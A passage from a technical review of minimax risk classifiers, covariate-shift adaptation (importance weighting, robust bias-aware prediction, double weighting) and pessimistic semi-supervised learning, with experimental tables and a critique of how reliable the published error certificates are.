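| Mammographic | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Haberman | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Indian liver | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Diabetes | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Credit | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Glass | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.42 |

The estimated error stayed within the bounds every time, and on five datasets the bounds were at most 0.06 apart. But the two narrowest gaps were on Haberman and Indian liver, where the MRC learned almost nothing. Always predicting the more common label gives an error of about 0.26 on the first and 0.29 on the second. Certifying a classifier that has learned so little is not much harder than the case with no inputs. The MRC's average rank was 2.7, behind the SVM at 2.0 and Fathony and colleagues' adversarial classifier at 2.5.

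The bounds also had no 95% guarantee. For features that range from 0 to 1, the paper's theorem requires a width of √((ln m + ln(2/0.05))/2)/√n, where m is the number of features. With 202 features, the most in any two-label problem here, that width is 2.12/√n. The experiments used 0.25/√n, less than an eighth of that. The bounds probably held anyway because the adversary can push every average in the most harmful direction at once, and real sampling errors rarely all fall in that direction.

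The 2022 experiments used a width of 0.3 standard errors. A single average falls within 0.3 standard errors of the true value about 24% of the time, so the chance that hundreds of them all do is no higher. Mazuelas and colleagues tested ten datasets with 20 random splits each, using the certificate to choose the scale of a Gaussian kernel. This takes one training run per candidate scale, compared with ten for ten-fold cross-validation. The average error was 19.7% for the randomized classifier, 17.4% for the deterministic one, and 17.1% for an SVM tuned by cross-validation. The certificates differed from the measured errors by around 0.05 for the randomized version and 0.1 for the more accurate deterministic one.

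### Training narrow and certifying wide

A width that is safe for every distribution is usually much larger than the actual error in a given sample's averages. Training with it penalizes the weights too heavily, so people shrink λ to gain accuracy. Shrinking λ also lowers the certificate, even if the classifier is no better. In the small case, 0.3 standard errors is about 0.01, so the certificate drops from 0.40 to 0.31 while the classifier still predicts 1 every time.

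Mazuelas, Romero and Grünwald offer a way out, which is to train with a narrow λ and certify afterwards with a wide one, λ_δ. The valid bound is

certificate + (λ_δ − λ)·|μ|.

In the small case this is 0.31 + 0.09 × 1 = 0.40, which restores the full guarantee. Solving the bound problem again for the trained classifier, with the wide set, can give a tighter bound. On two datasets, Adult and Pulsar, with 1,000 training examples each, bounds made this way were still informative. Reporting this second bound routinely would make sense, but most published comparisons give only the first.

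### Comparison with PAC-Bayes bounds

A PAC-Bayes bound applies to a classifier drawn at random from a distribution that the learner chooses after seeing the data. The bound is the average training error plus a penalty. The penalty grows with the distance between that distribution and one fixed in advance, and shrinks as the number of examples grows.

On the same ten datasets, Mazuelas and colleagues found the MRC certificates much tighter than PAC-Bayes bounds for an SVM. They attribute the looseness of the PAC-Bayes bounds to the chain of inequalities used to derive them, each of which can loosen the result. The comparison is uneven, however, because the PAC-Bayes bounds are built to hold with a stated probability, and the MRC certificates were computed with widths far too narrow for that guarantee. Choosing the kernel scale with the PAC-Bayes bound worked just as well, giving an average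 SVM error of 17.4%.

The small case allows a fairer comparison, with both bounds at 95% confidence. A standard PAC-Bayes bound that starts with equal weight on "always 1" and "always 0" gives an upper limit of about 0.43 on the error of always predicting 1, compared with the MRC's limit of 0.40. This is only one very simple problem, but the MRC's advantage here is much smaller than the published comparison suggests.

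Holding back some examples as a test set is a simpler alternative to both. With 185 held-out examples, Hoeffding's inequality gives the error of any fixed classifier to within 0.1, however many features it uses. An MRC must allow for errors in every feature average at once, but it can train on all the data. Self-certification is therefore most attractive when examples are too scarce to hold any back.

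### What the certificate depends on

The first requirement is that the examples are independent draws from the distribution on which the classifier will be used. Suppose the 185 examples were really 37 independent ones, each recorded five times. The correct interval would be plus or minus 0.22, and the worst-case error of always predicting 1 would be 0.52, which is worse than tossing a coin. Nothing in the training calculation would reveal the problem. (Versions for covariate shift, covered in the next section, drop the requirement that training and future inputs have the same distribution.)

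The certificate also depends on the choice of features. With too few, it is valid but high, as in the small case. Adding features rules out more distributions, but each new average also needs a width. With valid widths, an MRC also avoids the memorization problem from the last section, where each training input and label pair had its own marker. Each marker has an average of at most 1/n, which is less than its width, so the adversary can move all the probability to new inputs and make their labels uniformly random. With two labels, the certificate is then one half, which is accurate for a learner that only memorizes.

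The simplest formulas for valid widths also assume that the features were fixed before the learner saw the data. The 2020 experiments violated this assumption by using the training examples to choose the thresholds that defined the features. Widths can still be proved valid after such choices, but they must cover the whole family of candidate features.

The certificate also has a computational gap, because the maximum in φ is over every possible input. That is usually impossible to compute, so the software checks only the training inputs. Mazuelas, Romero and Grünwald prove that the resulting error vanishes as the number of inputs grows, and on Adult and Pulsar it quickly became small. But their formal correction is too large to use. For two labels, 2,000 features and 1,000 inputs, it is more than 60, when an error rate can't exceed 1. So even with wide λ, the certificates people compute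 in practice depend partly on experimental evidence.

### Larger problems and noisier labels

Later work has mostly extended MRCs to harder data. *Efficient Learning of Minimax Risk Classifiers in High Dimensions* (Bondugula, Mazuelas and Pérez, 2023) handles problems with many more features than examples, as with gene measurements. Its algorithm solves the problem with a few features, adds those that would lower the certificate most, drops those no longer needed, and repeats.

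MRCs are also hard to train on many examples or many classes. Ordinary large-scale training estimates an average loss from small batches, but an MRC's objective contains a maximum, which a batch can't estimate in the same way. Each input also adds a constraint for every non-empty set of labels, which is more than 10³⁰ with 100 classes. In *Efficient Large-Scale Learning of Minimax Risk Classifiers*, Bondugula, Mazuelas and Pérez (2025) add only the most violated constraints, which they find by sorting the labels by score, as Fathony and colleagues did. This cut training on the handwritten digits of MNIST from about 50 hours to 42 minutes. Training on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, took 27 hours, and the classifier was wrong on 55% of the images. Accuracy was often close to that of an SVM, but on one text dataset, real_sim, the MRC's error was 0.13 and the SVM's was 0.04.

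*Robust Minimax Boosting with Performance Guarantees* (Mazuelas and Álvarez, 2025) applies the idea to boosting, which combines the votes of many simple rules. Its features are the products of the label (+1 or −1) and each rule's vote. Flipping a random tenth of the labels multiplies each feature's average by 0.8, so with exact averages and no penalty the best weights stay the same. Ordinary boosting has no such protection. Across eight datasets, flipping a tenth of the training labels raised the average error of AdaBoost, the classic boosting method, from 18.3% to 22.3%, and that of the minimax version from 17.9% to 19.7%.

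These papers each set λ differently, and the reliability of the certificates varied accordingly.

| Experiments | Width for each average | Measured error above certificate | Example (error, certificate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazuelas and colleagues, 2020 | 0.25/√n | 0 of 6 datasets | Credit: 0.15, 0.17 |
| Bondugula and colleagues, 2023 | 1 standard error | 4 of 13 | GLIOMA: 0.38, 0.18 |
| Mazuelas and Álvarez, 2025, clean labels | 1/√n | 3 of 8 | Titanic: 0.22, 0.20 |
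| Bondugula and colleagues, 2025 | 0.01 standard deviations | 0 of 14 | MNIST: 0.05, 0.41 |

The worst miss was on GLIOMA, a brain tumour dataset with 50 samples, 4,434 variables and four classes. Self-certification was supposed to help most when data was scarce, as it was here. But a user who relied on the certificate would have expected at most 18% errors, when the best available estimate, from cross-validation, was 38%. In 2023 Bondugula and colleagues still counted this as agreement, because the cross-validated estimate was uncertain by 20 percentage points either way and the certificate fell at the edge of that range.

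The large-scale certificates held on every dataset but were often too loose to be useful. For MNIST, 0.01 standard deviations is roughly two and a half standard errors, much wider than in the earlier experiments. The errors there were also measured on the deterministic classifier. Its error is in general at most double the randomized classifier's, which on MNIST would guarantee only an error of at most 82%, compared with a measured error of 5%.

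### Tasks that change over time

An MRC needs only estimates of feature averages and their accuracy, so it can combine data from several related distributions. *Minimax Forward and Backward Learning of Evolving Tasks with Performance Guarantees* (2023) and *Supervised Learning with Evolving Tasks and Performance Guarantees* (Álvarez, Mazuelas and Lozano, 2025) apply this to sequences of tasks in which consecutive tasks are similar, such as classifying faces by gender at successive ages. Forward learning uses earlier tasks to improve the estimated averages for the current one, and backward learning uses later tasks to revise earlier ones. The methods estimate a separate rate of change for each feature, whereas most earlier methods used a single rate. The aim is to classify accurately even with fewer than 100 examples per task.

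Álvarez and colleagues assume that the changes between tasks are independent and zero on average, like the steps of a random walk. Their certificates therefore depend on this assumption as well as on the sampling error within each task. A steady trend in one direction would violate the assumption, and the calculated widths could then be too narrow.

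## What can be guaranteed when new inputs differ from the training inputs?

A minimax risk classifier's certificate depends on new examples coming from the same distribution as the training examples, and in practice they often don't. The mildest such change is covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the probability of each label given the input stays the same. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) gives the example of two hospitals where patients differ in age and background but the same symptoms point to the same diseases. The learner has labelled examples from the training distribution, called the source, but only unlabelled inputs from the new distribution, called the target.

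### Importance weighting

The standard remedy is importance weighting. Each training example gets a weight r(x) = P_trg(x)/P_src(x), which is how much more common its input is in the target than in the source. *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (2023) credits Hidetoshi Shimodaira's work of 2000 with the identity behind it:

E_trg[loss] = E_src[r(X) · loss].

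The weighted training loss therefore approaches the target loss as the number of examples grows, provided every input that can occur in the target can also occur in the source.

With a limited number of examples, the weighted loss can be far off. Suppose that 1% of the delivery firm's past orders were for night delivery, but half of its new orders will be. Each night delivery in the records gets a weight of 50, and each day delivery gets a weight of about 0.5. If the firm has 100 records, 70 of them on time, and only one is a night delivery, that delivery carries half of the total weight. A firm that makes one forecast for all orders would then forecast 0.85 if the night delivery was on time and 0.35 if it was late. A sample of 100 records also has a 37% chance of including no night deliveries. By a common rule of thumb, a weighted sample is about as informative as an unweighted sample whose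 size is the number of records divided by the average squared weight. That average is about 25 here, so the 100 records are about as informative as four unweighted ones.

*Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* (Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, 2010) shows that weighting can fail even in simple cases, and proves bounds on its error when the average squared weight is finite. For unbounded weights, the error term in these bounds shrinks with the 3/8 power of the number of examples, more slowly than the usual 1/2 power. The average squared weight can be very large even when it is finite. If source and target inputs follow bell curves of the same width whose centres are three standard deviations apart, it is e⁹, or about 8,100. If the curves share a centre but the target's variance is at least twice the source's, the average is infinite. Practitioners often cap or flatten the weights, which makes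 the estimate more stable but biased.

Weighting is also unnecessary when the model can represent the true label probabilities (Tian, 2024, *Lecture 3*). These probabilities have the lowest expected log loss for every input, so they minimize the average loss whatever the mix of inputs, and unweighted training finds them too, given enough data. With limited data, weighting can still help. *Towards a Unified Analysis of Kernel-based Methods Under Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that unweighted kernel methods learn at the best possible rate when the weights have an upper limit. When only the average squared weight has a limit, they still approach the truth but can be slower than the best possible rate, and a weighted version comes close to that rate.

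### A classifier that becomes unsure away from its data

Liu and Ziebart (2014), in *Robust Classification Under Sample Selection Bias*, leave the training averages unweighted and are pessimistic about the labels instead. Their adversary chooses label probabilities for every input, and the game is to

minimize over P̂ the maximum over P̌ of E_trg[−log P̂(Y|X)],

where P̌ must give each feature f(x, y) the same average over the source inputs as the true labels do. The adversary's constraint applies to source inputs, while the loss counts on target inputs.

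By the entropy theorem, the solution is the label distribution with the highest entropy on the target inputs that meets the constraint. To find it, put a price θ on the constraint, as in the derivation of the adversarial surrogate loss. The label probabilities q for an input x must then maximize

P_trg(x) · H(q) + P_src(x) · Σ_y q(y) θ·f(x, y),

where H is entropy. Dividing by P_trg(x) leaves the source-to-target ratio ρ(x) = P_src(x)/P_trg(x) in front of the second term, and the maximum is

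P̂(y|x) = exp(ρ(x) θ·f(x, y)) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Liu and Ziebart call this the robust bias-aware (RBA) classifier. With ρ = 1 it is ordinary logistic regression. Otherwise, for two labels, it multiplies the log-odds by ρ. If the log-odds θ·f would ordinarily be 2, a ratio of 1 gives a probability of 0.88, a ratio of 0.1 gives 0.55, and a ratio of 0 gives 0.5. This addresses the complaint about logistic regression's confidence on far-out inputs.

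The ratio can also raise confidence on inputs that the target rarely contains. A ratio of 3, for example, turns the same log-odds into a probability of 0.998. Since ρ multiplies every label's score equally, it never changes which label scores highest for given weights θ. The RBA classifier can therefore make different decisions from logistic regression only because fitting it produces different weights.

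Fitting requires no target labels. The gradient is the difference between the feature averages in the training data and those the classifier predicts for the same inputs, so no single example can dominate it the way one can in importance weighting.

For the delivery firm, ρ is 1.98 by day and 0.02 by night. If the only feature records whether a delivery was on time, and its source average is exactly 0.7, the RBA classifier forecasts a probability of on-time delivery of 0.702 by day and 0.502 by night. Logistic regression with the same feature forecasts 0.7 for both. Suppose that night deliveries are on time only a quarter of the time. Then the average loss on the new orders is 0.939 bits for the RBA classifier and 1.154 bits for logistic regression, which is worse than the 1 bit lost by always forecasting 0.5.

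A second feature that marked night deliveries would remove this advantage. If the averages were exact, they would then determine both probabilities and leave the adversary nothing to choose. Features therefore play a different role here than in logistic regression, because each extra feature mainly limits the adversary. With too few features, the adversary can meet its constraints using inputs that are rare in the target and leave the labels at even odds on most target inputs.

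### Why the classifier's entropy limits its loss

According to a theorem in *Shift-Pessimistic Active Learning Using Robust Bias-Aware Prediction* (Liu, Reyzin and Ziebart, 2015), the RBA classifier's expected log loss on the target is at most the entropy of its own predictions there, provided the true label distribution is in the uncertainty set.

The loss on an example is log Z(x) − ρ(x) θ·f(x, y). Since P_trg(x) · ρ(x) = P_src(x), averaging the second term over target inputs gives an average over source inputs:

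E_trg[loss] = E_trg[log Z(X)] − θ·E_src[f(X, Y)].

Every label distribution in the set has the same source averages, so P̂ has the same expected loss under each of them. The set includes P̂ itself, and when P̂ is the true distribution, its expected loss is its entropy.

With exact averages, the loss therefore equals the entropy. With slack in the constraints, P̂ has the lowest value of θ·E_src[f] that the slack allows, so every other distribution in the set gives a loss no higher than the entropy. If the slack is wide enough to cover sampling error with 95% probability, the bound holds with at least that probability.

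The learner can estimate this entropy from unlabelled target inputs, so it gets a limit on its target loss without seeing any target labels. This limit is never above the loss of a uniform guess, but it applies only to the average over all target inputs. In the delivery example, the night forecasts alone have a loss of 1.003 bits, slightly worse than the 1 bit of a uniform guess.

Liu and Ziebart also prove that importance weighting is a special case of the same game, in which the adversary must instead match the weighted averages E_src[r(X) f(X, Y)] on the target inputs. The constraint and the loss then apply to the same inputs, so ρ disappears from the formula, and fitting the classifier is the same as minimizing the weighted log loss. Importance weighting is therefore pessimistic too, but it assumes that the weighted averages describe the target reliably. That assumption fails for the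 firm, whose weighted average is 0.35 or 0.85 depending on one van.

### When the ratio is an estimate

All of these results require the true density ratio, which a learner almost never has. A common way to estimate it is to train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If there are equally many of each and the classifier gives an input a 20% chance of being from the source, the estimated ρ for that input is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25.

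If the estimate is wrong, P_trg(x) · ρ(x) no longer equals P_src(x), and the proof fails. Liu and colleagues (2015) write that the classifier is needlessly unsure almost everywhere if the estimated source density is too narrow, that the bound probably won't hold if it is too broad, and that the bound applies to some other population if the target density is wrong. For example, if the log-odds are 2 before scaling by the ratio and the true ratio is 0.1, an estimate of 0.5 gives a forecast of 0.73 instead of 0.55.

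Collecting more labels doesn't solve this. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) identifies a bias in weighted estimates that remains no matter how much data is collected, unless the estimated ratio approaches the true one. Researchers are still studying how accurate the ratio must be, and *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) examines both this question and how many samples are needed. *Statistical Analysis of Conditional Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Cross-Entropy Loss* (2025) estimates the ratio on one part of the data and uses it on another, which makes it possible to correct some of the resulting bias.

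The other assumptions can also fail, and *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) simulates breaking them one at a time. In one simulation, a hidden variable affects both the outcome and the chance of observing it. In the others, some target inputs lie far from nearly all source inputs, part of the source has no labels, or the outcomes for given inputs change between source and target. A learner generally cannot detect that last change without target labels.

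### The 2014 experiment

Liu and Ziebart compared the RBA classifier with logistic regression and importance-weighted logistic regression on four UCI datasets with two labels each: Mushroom, Car, Tic-tac-toe and Nursery. For each dataset, they drew 50 biased source samples and 50 unbiased target samples.

The RBA classifier had a significantly lower average log loss than a uniform guess (one bit) on all four datasets. Both competing methods were significantly worse than a uniform guess on Mushroom, Car and Tic-tac-toe. On Nursery they had lower average log loss than the RBA classifier, because the patterns they learned from the biased samples also held in the target. Even on Car, importance weighting did better than the RBA classifier on some of the 50 samples.

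These results support the theory, since a method with a loss limit of one bit stayed below one bit. They are weaker evidence that the method predicts better than its rivals. The rivals needed heavy regularization to avoid extreme losses, and enough of it would have brought any of them to exactly one bit. But a user without target labels wouldn't know how much to apply, which gives the RBA classifier a real advantage. Liu and Ziebart also capped the density ratios, and they estimated the densities using the selection probabilities that had created the bias. A hospital with a biased sample of patients usually couldn't do the same, because it doesn't know how the bias arose.

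### Choosing which labels to buy

Covariate shift also arises in active learning, where the learner has a pool of unlabelled inputs and requests labels one at a time. The most common strategy, uncertainty sampling, requests the label of the input the current classifier is least sure about. This selection causes covariate shift because it makes the labelled inputs unrepresentative of the pool.

Liu and colleagues show how uncertainty sampling can fail with logistic regression. In their example, the first two labels differ, one of them because of noise. The learner places a boundary between the two points and keeps requesting labels along it. Its predictions for the rest of the pool have high confidence, so it never requests the labels that would show they are wrong. An RBA classifier's predictions are uncertain wherever it has few labels, so uncertainty sampling requests labels in those regions.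 The entropy bound is another reason to use uncertainty sampling with RBA, since labels that reduce the classifier's entropy also reduce the limit on its loss.

The 2015 experiment used four small datasets (Iris, Seed, Banknote and E. coli) with 4 to 8 features. Liu and colleagues randomly split each dataset into training and test data 30 times and tracked performance over the first 20 labels. They tested logistic regression, its importance-weighted version and the RBA classifier, each with both uncertainty sampling and random choice.

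Active learning often hurt the two competing methods. On Iris and Seed, at every point up to 20 labels, both had significantly higher log loss with uncertainty sampling than logistic regression had with randomly chosen labels. On Banknote, the same was true for the first 10 labels. The RBA classifier with uncertainty sampling beat a uniform guess from the start, and its log loss was always lower than or comparable to every other method's. It also had the lowest error rate at almost every point.

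Ordinary methods did poorly except on E. coli. There, the patterns they learned from a few labels held for the rest of the data, so uncertainty sampling didn't mislead them. With 20 randomly chosen labels, both versions of logistic regression also had a lower log loss than the RBA classifier did with random labels.

The theory gives only limited support for these gains, because reducing an upper bound on the loss doesn't necessarily reduce the loss. The bound also assumes that the labelled inputs are drawn independently from some distribution, but the method chooses each input using the labels it already has. The theory also gives no estimate of how many labels the method saves. Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, had already proved bounds on the number of labels needed by a method that controls the variance of its importance weights.

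### More features and other losses

Ziebart left open whether pessimistic active learning works when inputs have many features, and the theory also needed strengthening. His group later made progress on both problems, but in settings where the learner doesn't choose its training samples.

In *Kernel Robust Bias-Aware Prediction under Covariate Shift*, Liu, Fathony and Ziebart (2017) use kernels to give the RBA classifier many more features, which leaves the adversary less freedom. They prove that the classifier's error rate approaches the lowest possible on the target as the amount of data grows, if the kernel is rich enough, every input can occur in both source and target, and the density ratio is exact. They tested the classifier on six tasks, with 20 samples each.

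| Dataset | Uniform guess, bits | Kernel RBA, bits | Kernel logistic regression, bits | Kernel importance weighting, bits | Accuracy, kernel RBA | Accuracy, kernel logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 2.00 | 1.92 | 16.41 | 87.69 | 38% | 37% |
| Segment | 2.81 | 2.53 | 9.62 | 83.75 | 71% | 70% |
| Sat | 2.81 | 2.44 | 205.27 | 111.57 | 33% | 30% |
| Abalone | 1.58 | 1.58 | 8.52 | 6.91 | 46% | 43% |
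| MNIST, 3 or 8 | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 88% | 86% |
| MNIST, 7 or 9 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 87% | 85% |

The differences in log loss are very large on the first four datasets, but accuracy differs by at most three percentage points. Pessimism prevented confident mistakes but did little to make the predicted labels more accurate. On Abalone, the kernel RBA classifier's loss was almost the same as that of a uniform guess, and the version without a kernel was slightly more accurate, at 48%. The MNIST images have 784 pixels, so the method can handle many inputs, but the shift there was only noise added to the test images, and the gains were small.

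In *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views*, Liu and Ziebart (2017) acknowledge that the original method can be too cautious in high dimensions. With many features, source and target are easy to tell apart, so ρ is close to zero for most target inputs and the forecasts are nearly uniform. They therefore let the user name groups of features, or views, whose relationship to the label should carry over to the target. For each view, the classifier uses a separate ratio based only on that view's features, which is usually less extreme.

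They tested this on documents in six categories, training on two languages and testing with one of them replaced. A uniform guess has a loss of 2.58 bits. The original RBA classifier had a loss between 2.38 and 2.54, so it had learned very little, while the version with views had a loss between 1.69 and 1.96. Logistic regression had a loss between 6.5 and 12.7. On the two-label Spam dataset, the original RBA classifier had a loss of 1.80 bits, well above the one-bit limit guaranteed when the theory's conditions hold, and the version with views had a loss of 0.85. The version with views improves on the original by adding an assumption about what carries over to the new inputs, so it is less pessimistic.

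The same paper replaces log loss with zero-one loss. On four datasets, the resulting classifier was 1.2 to 4.6 percentage points more accurate than the adversarial classifier that ignores the shift. It also beat an SVM and an importance-weighted SVM on all four, though its lead over them was not significant on Seed. The two SVMs had identical accuracy to three decimals on every dataset, so the weights apparently had no effect and the comparison was a weak test of importance weighting. Liu and Ziebart also prove that the gap between the learned classifier's worst-case loss and the best its family can achieve shrinks in proportion to 1/n, if the densities are exact and there is enough regularization.

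High dimensions are manageable when a user can specify which features carry over, and the theory is stronger when the density ratio is known. Neither advance settles the original question about active learning, because these experiments and proofs use fixed samples.

Chen, Monfort, Liu and Ziebart extended the approach to regression in 2016. There is no uniform distribution over all numbers, so their method starts from a broad base forecast and returns to it where source data are scarce. *Learning Calibrated Uncertainties for Domain Shift* (2020) applies the idea to deep networks by training the predictor together with a network that distinguishes source images from target images. The predictor's better-calibrated confidence helped choose which of its own guesses to reuse as training labels. The paper warns that the learned ratios may not match the true ones, so the entropy bound doesn't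 carry over to these networks.

### Weighting both sides

Importance weighting fails where the target has much more probability than the source. The RBA classifier has little to say about those inputs, and can be overconfident where the imbalance is reversed. Segovia-Martín, Mazuelas and Liu (2023), in *Double-Weighting for Covariate Shift Adaptation*, combine the two in a minimax risk classifier. They give training examples a weight β(x) and target inputs a weight α(x), chosen so that

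α(x) · P_trg(x) = β(x) · P_src(x).

Importance weighting sets α to 1, and the RBA classifier sets β to 1. Double weighting caps β at a limit C and lowers α to compensate. For the delivery firm, a cap of 5 reduces the weight of a night delivery from 50 to 5 and gives night orders an α of 0.1. The worst-case sampling error in the averages becomes ten times smaller, an improvement that would otherwise take 100 times as much data. But the classifier's scores for night orders also shrink to a tenth of their size, so its forecasts for those orders are less confident.

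Across 21 tests on five datasets, double weighting had the lowest error or tied for it in 17. The 2014 RBA classifier was never the best. Most of the improvement came from five text-classification tasks with a natural shift over time, where double weighting had error rates of 11% to 22% and the other methods 34% to 43%. Elsewhere it usually beat the best alternative by only one or two percentage points. The comparison leaves out a classifier that ignores the shift, so it doesn't show how much of the gap on the text tasks, if any, arose because the other methods' weights increased their error.

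The minimum value found in training is again a certificate for the target if the widths λ cover the errors in the averages. Segovia-Martín and colleagues instead choose the smallest widths that leave at least one distribution in the uncertainty set. These widths may not cover the sampling error, so the published certificates are only approximate.

### When the labels shift too

Assuming covariate shift is often too optimistic. People who answer an online health survey, for example, may differ from others of the same age and background in unmeasured ways. *Learning from a Biased Sample* (Sahoo, Lei and Wager, 2022; still under revision in June 2026) allows for this by assuming that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, a person's outcome can raise or lower their chance of being in the sample by a factor of at most Γ. Setting Γ = 1 gives covariate shift.

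Suppose that for some input the outcome is +10 with probability 2/3 and −10 with probability 1/3. The forecast with the lowest squared error is 3.33. With Γ = 1.25, the adversary can raise the probability of −10 from 1/3 to 5/12, and the pessimistic forecast falls to 1.67. With Γ = 1.5, the pessimistic forecast is zero.

This method doesn't need a density ratio if the predictor is unrestricted. The adversary acts on each input separately and the predictor can respond to each separately, so the best forecast is the same whatever the mix of target inputs. (The RBA adversary's constraints are averages over all inputs, which is why the mix matters there.)

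Sahoo and colleagues also show why it helps to keep the adversary from changing the mix of inputs. In their example, a second, less common input has outcomes of +4 or −4 with the same probabilities. If the adversary can change the mix as well, it concentrates on the input with the larger errors. At Γ = 1.5, the forecast for that input falls to 1, while the forecast for the other input stays at 1.33. Their method did better than this alternative in tests on hospital stays and health surveys. But Γ has to come from outside knowledge, since it can't be estimated from the biased sample.

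### Never worse than the source classifier

A more modest aim is to do no worse than a classifier that ignores the shift. Kouw and Loog (2017), in *Target contrastive pessimistic risk for robust domain adaptation*, guarantee this without a density ratio, and without assuming covariate shift at all. Their rule starts with the ordinary source classifier h_S and a set of unlabelled target inputs, and chooses the classifier h that will

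minimize over h the maximum over labellings q of [loss(h, q) − loss(h_S, q)],

where both losses are averages over those target inputs. The adversary can choose any labels, including probabilistic ones. Choosing h = h_S makes the difference zero for every labelling, so the minimum can't be above zero. The true labels are one of the possible labellings, so the chosen classifier's loss on them is at most that of h_S.

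The guarantee covers only the surrogate loss on the target inputs used in training, not the error rate. For discriminant analysis, which fits a bell curve to the inputs of each class, Kouw and Loog prove that the loss is strictly lower. This is less useful than it sounds because the loss also measures how well the curves fit the inputs, so moving the curves towards the target inputs reduces it whatever the labels are.

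Their tests on heart disease data from four hospitals show the difference. They trained on one hospital and tested on another, for all 12 pairs, and measured the chance that a classifier scores a random sick patient above a random healthy one, which is 0.5 for guessing. When they trained on the Swiss data and tested on the Californian data, the average loss of the linear version of discriminant analysis fell from 494.9 to −54.5, but this chance was only 0.546.

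The least-squares version had the best average score over the 12 pairs (0.730). Kernel mean matching, a form of importance weighting, scored 0.514, and the RBA classifier scored 0.528. But in most pairs the least-squares version had the same loss as the source classifier to three decimals, so it had probably changed that classifier very little. Its lead is therefore mostly evidence that the other methods made predictions worse when their assumptions failed. On seven UCI datasets with an artificial selection bias, where those assumptions were closer to true, kernel mean matching scored 0.696 and the least-squares version 0.680. The RBA classifier came last, at 0.579.

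## Can unlabelled data be used without risk of doing worse?

The rule that Kouw and Loog used to avoid doing worse than the source classifier comes from earlier work on semi-supervised learning. There, a learner has a few labelled examples and many more unlabelled inputs, all from the same distribution, so there is no shift. Labels are often hard to get (a doctor has to read each scan), while inputs are easy to collect. The obvious baseline is a supervised classifier trained on the labelled examples alone, and many semi-supervised methods sometimes do worse.

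### How extra data can hurt

Self-training fits a classifier to the labelled examples, uses it to guess the missing labels, retrains on everything, and repeats until the guesses stop changing. Expectation maximization (EM) is similar but gives each input a probability for every label. Loog (2015), in *Contrastive Pessimistic Likelihood Estimation for Semi-Supervised Classification*, traces these methods to the 1960s and 1970s and notes that both can get much worse as the number of unlabelled inputs grows. The usual cause is a model family that can't fit the data properly. More labelled data typically helps even a badly fitting model, but unlabelled data may make it fit clusters of inputs that have little to do with the classes.

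Deep networks mostly use a version of self-training that treats the network's own confident guesses, called pseudo-labels, as training labels. This is reliable only if the confident guesses are right (*C-Score*, 2026). In *Don't fear the unlabelled*, Schmutz, Humbert and Mattei (2022) give an example with two classes whose inputs overlap slightly. A network trained only on the labelled examples learned the true label probabilities, but adding pseudo-labels made it underestimate the probability of one class over part of the input range. Semi-supervised methods often assume that inputs in the same cluster share a label, which is hard to check with few labels.

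### The contrastive pessimistic rule

Loog's method applies to models that give a joint probability p(x, y|θ) to an input and its label, where θ stands for the model's parameters. Each unlabelled input u_i gets soft labels q_ki, which are probabilities that add up to 1 over the classes k. The log-likelihood of the full training set is then

L(θ, q) = Σ_i log p(x_i, y_i|θ) + Σ_i Σ_k q_ki log p(u_i, k|θ).

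The supervised parameters θ_sup maximize the first sum. Maximum contrastive pessimistic likelihood (MCPL) estimation chooses θ to

maximize over θ the minimum over q of [L(θ, q) − L(θ_sup, q)].

The adversary picks the soft labels that minimize the gain over the supervised model, and the learner picks the model that maximizes this smallest gain. The guarantee follows as it did for Kouw and Loog's rule. The learner can keep θ_sup for a gain of zero, so the smallest gain is never negative, and the true labels are among the adversary's options. The new model therefore has at least as high a likelihood as the supervised one on the full training set with its true labels.

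Suppose a model describes each of two equally common classes by a bell curve of variance 1 and only has to learn the two centres. It has one labelled example of class A at 0, one of class B at 2, and an unlabelled input at 4. Self-training labels the unlabelled input B, while the adversary in Loog's game gives it a probability of about 0.90 of being B.

| Method | Centre of A | Centre of B | Boundary | Gain in log-likelihood if input is B | Gain if input is A |
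|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-training | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.00 | −0.50 |
| MCPL | 0.38 | 2.94 | 1.66 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

Self-training gains slightly more than MCPL if its guess is right, but loses if the guess is wrong. MCPL gains the same amount either way because it moves both centres towards the new input.

The example also shows why a higher likelihood doesn't guarantee a lower error rate. MCPL moves the boundary between the classes from 1 to 1.66. If most new inputs in that range belong to class B, the classifier will make more mistakes than before.

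### Why discriminant analysis always gains

Returning the supervised model unchanged trivially guarantees doing no worse. For linear discriminant analysis (LDA), in which the bell curves of all classes share one covariance matrix, Loog proves that MCPL does strictly better than the supervised model.

The proof uses the fact that LDA's fitted class centres, weighted by class frequency, average to the mean of all the inputs used in fitting. That is the mean of the labelled inputs for the supervised model, and the mean of the labelled and unlabelled inputs together for MCPL, whatever soft labels the adversary chooses. The two models can be identical only if these means are equal, which has probability zero when features vary continuously. The supervised model's gain is zero, so if MCPL's worst-case gain were also zero, the game would have two different solutions. Its solution is unique, so MCPL's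 worst-case gain must be above zero. With discrete features the two means can coincide, and Loog proves a strict gain only on average.

All of this concerns the likelihood of the training inputs. Loog offers no theorem about likelihood on new data or about error rates.

### Likelihood and error on sixteen datasets

Loog tested the method on 16 UCI datasets with 1,000 random splits each. The number of labelled examples ranged from 8 to 150 and was equal to twice the number of features plus the number of classes. He split the remaining examples about equally between unlabelled training inputs and test data.

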